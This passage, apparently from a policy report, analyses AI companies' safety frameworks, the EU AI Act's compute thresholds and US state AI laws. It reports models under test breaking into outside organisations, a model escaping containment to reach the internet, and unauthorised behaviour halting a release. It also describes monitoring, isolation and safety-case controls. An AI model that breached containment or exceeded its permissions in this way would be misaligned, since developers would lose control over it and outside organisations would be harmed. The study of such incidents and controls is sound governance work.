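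### AI as a normal technology

Sceptics also have a theory of risk, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even to tools that work well. They think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also expect companies to have good reasons to use these, because a business that deploys unreliable AI where mistakes have serious consequences will lose money or face regulators. They therefore see accidents, misuse and the concentration of power as the main dangers, and a society that can absorb shocks as the best defence.

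Supporters of this theory can also protect it from contrary evidence. They can dismiss a high test score because tests don't measure usefulness in real work, and rapid adoption because many people use AI only for small tasks. Both replies are often right. But if supporters can always use them, neither better models nor more users could show that the theory is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim is easy to check, because researchers can enter AI systems and teams of skilled forecasters in the same competitions. The persuasion claim is harder to check, because an experiment in which AI changes people's minds counts against it only if those people end up worse off.

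Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control is also testable. It relies on incentives that would be weaker than they think if companies gave poorly supervised AI authority over important decisions and prospered for years. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that a truly general AI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology, but they still disagreed about how likely such an AI was to arrive that soon.

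## AI companies' safety frameworks

The companies building the most capable AI models had to write safety rules while researchers still disagreed about which theory of the danger was right. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both are safety frameworks, company policies that set out which safeguards a model's abilities require. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted similar policies after Anthropic.

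### The theory of 2023

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as it recalled when announcing a later version (Anthropic, 2026). They could answer questions but do very little by themselves. A catastrophe would require someone who wanted to cause one and had access to a model whose answers were good enough to help.

The frameworks therefore concentrated on a short list of dangerous abilities. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The companies expected tests to show when a model had acquired one of these abilities, and they would then add safeguards before going further. The most important moment was release, when the public would get access.

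Anthropic called its rules if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The approach appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous, because they could still agree on what to do if it did. It also seemed to suit a risk that nobody had yet observed, since the company would pay for the strictest safeguards only once a model needed them.

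### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for biological and chemical weapons out of concern that a model might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise to make one. Testers first gave a model quick tests of its biological knowledge. A model that did badly could not be much help in making a weapon, so Anthropic could release it with its ordinary safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2).

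A model that crossed the threshold needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones, and tighter security to prevent thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not provide all these safeguards in time.

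It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Within a few years, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but high scores didn't show that it was high either, since knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials are also slow. If, hypothetically, a trial took nine months and the company released a model every three months, three newer models would be out by the time the results arrived.

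Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on the relevant models in May 2025. The company says it adds the safeguards as a precaution when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The rule therefore affected what the company did, although in practice it had come to apply when a model might have crossed the threshold.

### What the texts already said about training

The early frameworks covered development as well as release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the early policies typically called for tests during training as well as before and after release. They also set conditions for halting development. In *On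 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for setting separate thresholds for release and further training.

According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary posted online, OpenAI also planned to test models during training, at least every time their effective compute doubled. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. A model trained with 100 times the effective compute of its predecessor would pass six doublings, so OpenAI would test it at least six times before training finished.

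But these tests mainly measured what a model could do, and the safeguards for training began only at a very high level of ability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company could not release a model that reached the "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the next threshold, "Critical". How dangerous a model is in training also depends on what it can access, such as the internet or other computers, which a threshold based on ability alone does not take into account.

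### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic replaced much of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. It judged that the first version had usefully pushed its staff to build better classifiers, because they could not launch models without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish such documents.

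Anthropic had also expected to use each threshold to show other companies and governments that a danger was real, and to persuade them to act too, but this had failed. It was often unsure whether its own models had crossed a threshold, so its case was weak. Governments moved slowly, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for later levels also began to look impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research organisation, had reported that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

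The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. It kept the existing safeguards but removed the language implying that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

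Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change. He argued that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and that even the ASL-3 safeguards had taken great effort. Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others went on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose that admitting it costs a company D in delayed sales. If the company says nothing, there is a probability p that outsiders later show that the model had crossed, which costs R in lost trust. Looking only at money, silence is cheaper whenever

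pR < D

If disclosing a risk would cost a company $500 million and being caught concealing it would cost $2 billion (both figures are invented), silence has the lower expected cost unless the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. Inconclusive tests keep that chance low, because outsiders cannot easily prove anything either. Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards without being certain they were needed, which suggests that it did not always follow this incentive, but those safeguards were affordable. The temptation to stay silent would have been greater at a threshold that might force a pause. Dropping the commitment to pause reduces the cost of disclosure, so it should make the company more willing to report what it finds.

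### A broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some said that employees had repeatedly described the policy as a binding promise, and that people had chosen careers partly because of it. They argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever a pause becomes inconvenient. Some also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to make a great deal of money when the company went public. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

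The text gave Anthropic more freedom than many people realised. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this escape clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. But the clause was in a footnote, and the company did little to correct the common impression that it would stop regardless of what competitors did.

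Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred that Anthropic drop it openly, because a company that planned to use the escape clause would have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the new reports.

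The revision mixed changes based on evidence with changes based on competition:

| Change in February 2026 | Main reason | A correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the implied promise to pause | Rivals had not made the same promise, and governments had not required it | No |
| Making protection against state-level theft a recommendation for the industry | Too costly or difficult for one company to provide alone | No |
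| Publishing overall Risk Reports | Thresholds had proved ambiguous, and an earlier report had been useful | Mostly |
| No longer specifying safeguards several levels ahead | Experience of how hard they were to define in advance | Partly |
| Removing radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations | Anthropic gave none | Unclear |

Anthropic did learn that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. That finding supports the use of Risk Reports, which can describe an uncertain danger better than a threshold can. But it is a poor reason to drop the pause, since such uncertainty is normally a reason for more caution. Competition explains the decision to drop the pause much better.

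### Models under test break into real organisations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August. In September Google disclosed three cases from May, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. At the end of November, Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reported that none of the incidents had yet had significant consequences.

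In their frameworks, the companies had assumed that serious harm would come mostly after release, when somebody misused a model. In these cases, the models were still being tested when they did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. The companies had also treated tests as a way to measure danger. But testing whether a model can attack computers means letting it try, so the test is safe only if the barriers around it hold.

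OpenAI had also monitored too little of its models' activity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of new models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for success. The company considered these the most dangerous activities and did not monitor all other runs in which a model could use tools. A day before OpenAI announced the break-in, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had reported that limited use inside the company revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed.

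Anthropic's review shows why partial monitoring is a problem. If each of the three organisations corresponds to a single test run (the real number may be higher), a random check of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs would miss all three about 98 per cent of the time. Reading a sample is a reasonable way to learn how a model usually behaves, but it will probably miss a rare break-in.

The list of dangerous abilities held up better than the assumptions about when harm would occur. OpenAI had included cybersecurity since 2023, but it placed no model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until 1 September 2026, so in July no model's cybersecurity rating triggered the rule requiring safeguards during development. Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations from its policy only five months before the disclosures. Williams and Freund guessed that the company had come to think such attacks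 unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may still be true, but this reasoning left out the kind of incident that happened next. The February policy did extend the Risk Reports to some models used only inside the company, so Anthropic had begun to consider risks from unreleased models before July.

### OpenAI moves its safeguards earlier

OpenAI responded within a month. On 18 August it said it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. It cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

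The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and flag anything suspicious for more thorough automated investigation. If this finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

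On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Despite the new controls, on 20 September a model in training got past the barriers around it and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour.

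OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards. During research, models have no live connection to the internet and work behind several layers of isolation. If staff order a research job to stop, a central control can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. During internal use, employees may give a model access to the internet, internal messages and code. Isolation is then much less useful, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on real-time monitoring. IT之家 reports that the company expects the extra work to delay releases.

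### Safety cases

OpenAI's larger change was to shift the burden of proof. Under an if-then commitment, a company carries on unless a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas a safety case requires the company to argue, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough before it goes ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. This nearly reverses Robert Kehoe's 1925 rule, under which leaded petrol would stay on sale until somebody proved it harmful.

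A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones that people can check. OpenAI agreed in November to let Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, assess whether its models might secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' aims.
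- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Such arguments can look stronger than they are, because several claims may fail for the same reason. In the reactor example, one shut valve could disable both emergency pumps. Similarly, a single flaw in training might lead a model both to subvert its developers and to hide its reasoning. Engineers also understand pumps much better than they understand AI models.

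OpenAI accepts much of this. It calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that companies can soon make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Companies also write their own safety cases, so much depends on who checks them. Apollo, one of four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

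### Anthropic after the incidents

Anthropic kept using the Roadmap it had introduced in February. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round the company's biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can lead a company to act, although Anthropic wrote the goal and judged the result itself. The goal also concerned misuse by outsiders, the danger that the 2023 policy already covered.

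Anthropic reportedly crossed one of its own thresholds in November, though the evidence is second-hand. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by an editor, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. The news came the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Techkoll also cites a claim that Anthropic first stated in its filings for the sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by 10 November stated that it "has met" it.

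If the report is right, crossing the threshold had lighter consequences than it once would have. The policy used to set a lower threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version replaced this with a model that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Although this threshold was higher, Anthropic committed only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap if a model reached it. Supporters of the revision could say that the company admitted crossing the threshold because the consequences were lighter, as they had predicted, but an admission now leads to much less.

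Anthropic also took steps that its February policy had not required. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on later ones. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports his statement that no incident had prompted the delay, so by his account it was a precaution rather than a correction in the sense used here. The 14-day wait is short compared with the months between major models, so it may slow research only slightly.

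### Learning or weak commitment

Both companies revised their frameworks quickly by the standards of most regulators:

| Framework | Event | Time since the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Second version, October 2024 | 13 months |
| | Implied promise to pause removed, February 2026 | 29 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 | 16 months |
| | Rewrite announced, August 2026 | 32 months |
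| | Policy covering training, internal use and release, November 2026 | 35 months |

Smaller changes came even faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Executives can revise a company policy this quickly because they do not need to ask a legislature or wait for public comments. Anthropic used the same freedom to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI used it to tighten its controls on training, so speed alone is not evidence that a company is learning.

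It is more useful to ask what prompted a change and who gave something up for it. OpenAI's August measures followed a specific failure, addressed activities the company had left unmonitored, and used computing power that could have gone to research. That looks like learning, although fear of regulators and lawsuits may have helped. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI learned from a break-in rather than from the tests in its framework, and the September failure showed that it had not yet learned enough.

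Anthropic's February revision looks more like weak commitment. The company changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the old one would have become very expensive to follow, and it said so. That openness was better than quietly ignoring the promise later. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still applies when pausing is expensive, and this one did not last until then.

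Anthropic and OpenAI now both say they need rules that also bind their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of AI development. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block either. On the same day, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds, with proof of adequate safeguards before any developer crossed one, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. The first requirement would be to show that people could monitor the model well enough. A common rule would weaken the argument that one company cannot reasonably stop while its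 competitors continue. But if the rule relied on another mistaken theory of where the danger lies, it would probably be slower to correct than a single company's framework.

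## The EU AI Act and thresholds of training compute

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, binds every company that sells frontier AI in the EU. It contains two theories of risk. Under the first, from 2021, the danger of an AI system depends on what people use it for. Lawmakers added the second in 2023, when they decided that some models were risky whatever their use, and chose the amount of computation used in training as a way to identify them.

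### AI as a product

The European Commission published its draft in April 2021. It treated an AI system as a product, like a lift or a toy, whose maker has to show that it is safe before selling it. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, describes four levels of risk, which depend mostly on the system's intended use:

| Level | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
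| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Limited | A chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | A spam filter | None |

Judging AI risk by use made sense in 2021, when most AI products did one job. Similar software could filter spam or rank job applicants, so regulators could infer little about the possible harm from the technique. The Commission also hoped that a law about uses, an approach known as technology neutrality, would outlast one about techniques.

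ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit rules based on intended use, because the model behind it could write a poem, rank job applicants or explain a chemical procedure. OpenAI could not assess every use in advance, and a business that used the model for recruitment could not see how OpenAI had trained it. A list of intended uses would also leave out misuse, such as seeking help with a weapon.

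France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In November 2023 they wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". France and Germany also had young companies building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. That December, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

Ojanen concludes that this departure from technology neutrality made the Act more durable, because without it the law would have been badly outdated from the start. He is convincing about the Act's scope, but a law can cover the right kind of technology and still identify the dangerous examples by a measure that soon becomes outdated. The new chapter was a correction in the sense used here, since lawmakers changed the draft after a new product exposed a gap in it. The correction was fairly cheap because nobody had yet spent money complying.

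### Two tiers of model

The chapter requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this second tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

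Outsiders can estimate a language model's total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more per parameter.

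Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published those for Kimi K2 a year later. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the estimate of its training compute uses the smaller number.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
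| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Compared with the EU threshold | Nearly 4 times | Less than a third |

The Act's presumption covers Llama but not Kimi K2, which took about a thirteenth as much computation to train. Yet Kimi K2 scores higher on many common tests of coding and mathematics.

### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If they cut it to a third every year, which is close to some published estimates, and a model needed 10^25 operations in 2023, a model with the same ability would need only 10^25/27, or about 4 × 10^23, three years later.

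Another is distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability with little computation. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, count the computation spent on producing artificial training data. But a company can also distil a competitor's model, and it may not know how much computation that model took. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that efficient variants of a larger general-purpose model still count as general-purpose models. They therefore stay in the basic tier, but that status alone does not place them in the stricter one.

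Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it responds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before replying and which does better on many tasks when it has longer to reason. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs about 6 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

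Changes to an existing model can also go uncounted. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a business that modifies a model is presumed to become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 operations. That is more computation than Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2 from scratch. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, assumed that no existing modification was that large.

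Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the compute count is open to dispute. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, or a model may keep learning after release, and lawyers would have to decide which operations to include. A company close to the threshold could choose whichever counting method kept it below.

The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are not considered exceptional. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects hundreds of models to pass it within a few years, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, an article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26.

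Whether that would be an improvement depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day needs to rise as companies train larger ones, while one meant to identify abilities that looked dangerous in 2023 needs to fall, because those abilities now take less computation. Under the Act, the threshold should reflect "the state of the art", which fits the first purpose better, but the Act also cites algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, and those could justify lowering it.

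### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of the threshold is that companies know early how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve chips before training starts, when there is no model to test. Another article by Pinsent Masons explains that the Act relies on this planning, and that providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have. A count of operations is also harder to dispute than the ambiguous results of Anthropic's weapons tests.

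A model above the threshold is only presumed to present systemic risk. The company can try to show that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Kimi K2 is therefore not exempt, but somebody has to notice it and argue for designating it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies, and concede that nobody has found a better property of a model to use.

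A rough first filter is acceptable if the second stage works, but the EU's second stage barely existed for a year. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a risky model. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on those alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it appointed the panel's experts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Staffing was already a concern in February 2025, when LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* described the Commission as under-resourced.

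### How the Act can be corrected

The Act gives the EU several ways to change its rules:

| Means | What it can change | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold | The 10^25 line and any benchmarks used with it | Not used by 27 July |
| Delegated act on the high-risk list | Uses within the areas already listed | Not used by 27 July |
| Yearly review of the bans and the high-risk list | Proposals for lawmakers | Lawmakers added two bans in July |
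| Wider reviews | The list's areas and the Act as a whole | First reports due in 2028 and 2029 |
| Code of practice | How companies meet their duties for models | In place since July 2025 |
| Alerts from the scientific panel | The treatment of a single model | Panel in place since June |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission could therefore change the threshold within about half a year of deciding to, whereas changing Europe's definition of a modified organism took a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary", but in practice the Commission judges when that is.

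The European Commission has had reasons to update the threshold. Its *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) includes one study of training compute thresholds and another of how to identify high-impact capabilities. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Contrary evidence exists and has reached the people who can change the rule, so the threshold meets two of the conditions for lock-in. The case for lock-in is still weak, because the rule was only two years old in August 2026 and people disagree about whether the threshold should go up or down. Companies also need some warning of which duties will apply to a model they are about to train.

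The high-risk list is harder to change. Ojanen points out that the Commission can add a use only if it falls within an area already on the list, such as education or law enforcement, so regulating a danger in a new area requires new legislation. But he also worries that frequent delegated acts let officials make political choices without a parliamentary debate. Parliament can block such an act but cannot amend it.

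The code of practice is the easiest part to revise. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for developers of systemic-risk models to have a safety framework and specifies some of the contents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment, under which a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the management works.

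The AI Office has also begun to collect evidence. It sent its first formal requests for information, which included questions about security and outside testing, on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The scientific panel later contributed to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about every case in which a model had breached containment. The answers could show whether rules that mostly concern products on the market apply too late for models that breach containment during testing.

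### The amending law of July 2026

The largest change to the Act so far came through ordinary legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

| Change | Main reason given | A correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | Technical standards and national authorities were late | No |
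| Duties for high-risk products, such as lifts, moved from August 2027 to August 2028 | The same | No |
| Weaker duty to improve staff's understanding of AI | Burden on companies, especially small ones | No |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Widespread use of such systems | Yes |

The delays were partly a response to experience. Companies were supposed to rely on European standards that did not yet exist, so enforcing the duties would have left them guessing how to comply. But this was evidence about whether companies could comply, not about how often recruitment software treats people unfairly. The European Commission had introduced its proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation. According to the amending law, the level of protection is preserved, but that is hard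 to accept for someone rejected by such software during the sixteen-month delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so another postponement would need another law.

The bans responded to harm that people had already suffered. They also go beyond the theory of 2021, because a maker can no longer avoid responsibility by naming a harmless purpose. From 2 December 2026 a company may not sell a system intended to make such images, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result.

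The amending law left the 10^25 threshold and the list of high-risk uses unchanged. The Commission could already change the threshold without lawmakers, so leaving it unchanged does not show that they rejected a new one. New evidence of harm explains the bans, which are a small part of the amending law. Administrative delay and commercial pressure explain most of the rest.

### The American texts

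American rules use a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, which Llama 3.1 405B does not reach. It first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, to address the particular danger that a small specialised model might help design a pathogen. The Commerce Department could update the numbers without Congress, but a president could also revoke the whole order without Congress, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

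California tried to put the compute threshold into law. Its first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

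| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

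California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update the definitions. Any update requires the legislature to act, so California's compute threshold is harder to change than Europe's.

SB 53 lets each company decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards they require. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would allow a company to drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Companies can therefore correct their frameworks quickly, but the law enforces a promise only while it remains in the framework.

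The statute does fix the theory of risk in outline. A company must describe capability thresholds, how it tests for them and how it reduces the risks. It must consider catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an attack or crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and his colleagues describe would fall outside that definition. California also made capability thresholds compulsory a few months before Anthropic reported that its own had proved ambiguous. Companies may use other evidence as well, but they cannot abandon thresholds unless the legislature agrees.

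SB 53 covers some dangers that arise before release. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. In this respect the law went further than the companies' early frameworks.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole businesses, partly because financial products change too quickly for regulators to write a separate rule for each one.

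Under this approach, nobody would have to decide whether o1 was a frontier model, because OpenAI would be covered anyway. The rules could also cover activities that are not tied to any particular model, such as guarding research secrets or watching for sabotage by staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that dangerous behaviour would probably first appear during training, when it is hardest to assess. The break-ins during testing a year later partly support their argument.

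Spending is still a proxy, and a spending threshold would need updating as costs change. A company might divide its work among subsidiaries, though a law can count their spending together, as SB 53 does with revenue. A revenue test could miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars before it sells anything.

A capable model from a company that spends relatively little is harder to cover. At ordinary prices for renting chips, the final training run for Kimi K2 would probably have cost less than $10 million, although Moonshot AI must have spent much more on research and earlier experiments. A spending threshold aimed at the largest American firms could miss such a company. California's combination of tests would miss it too, because a developer's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's power to designate an individual model below its compute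 threshold covers this case better, provided the AI Office learns of the model in time.

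## Government AI safety institutes

The institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, study the models that companies agree to show them. They cannot stop a release or, unlike the EU's AI Office, legally require a company to answer questions about its models.

### Why governments began testing models

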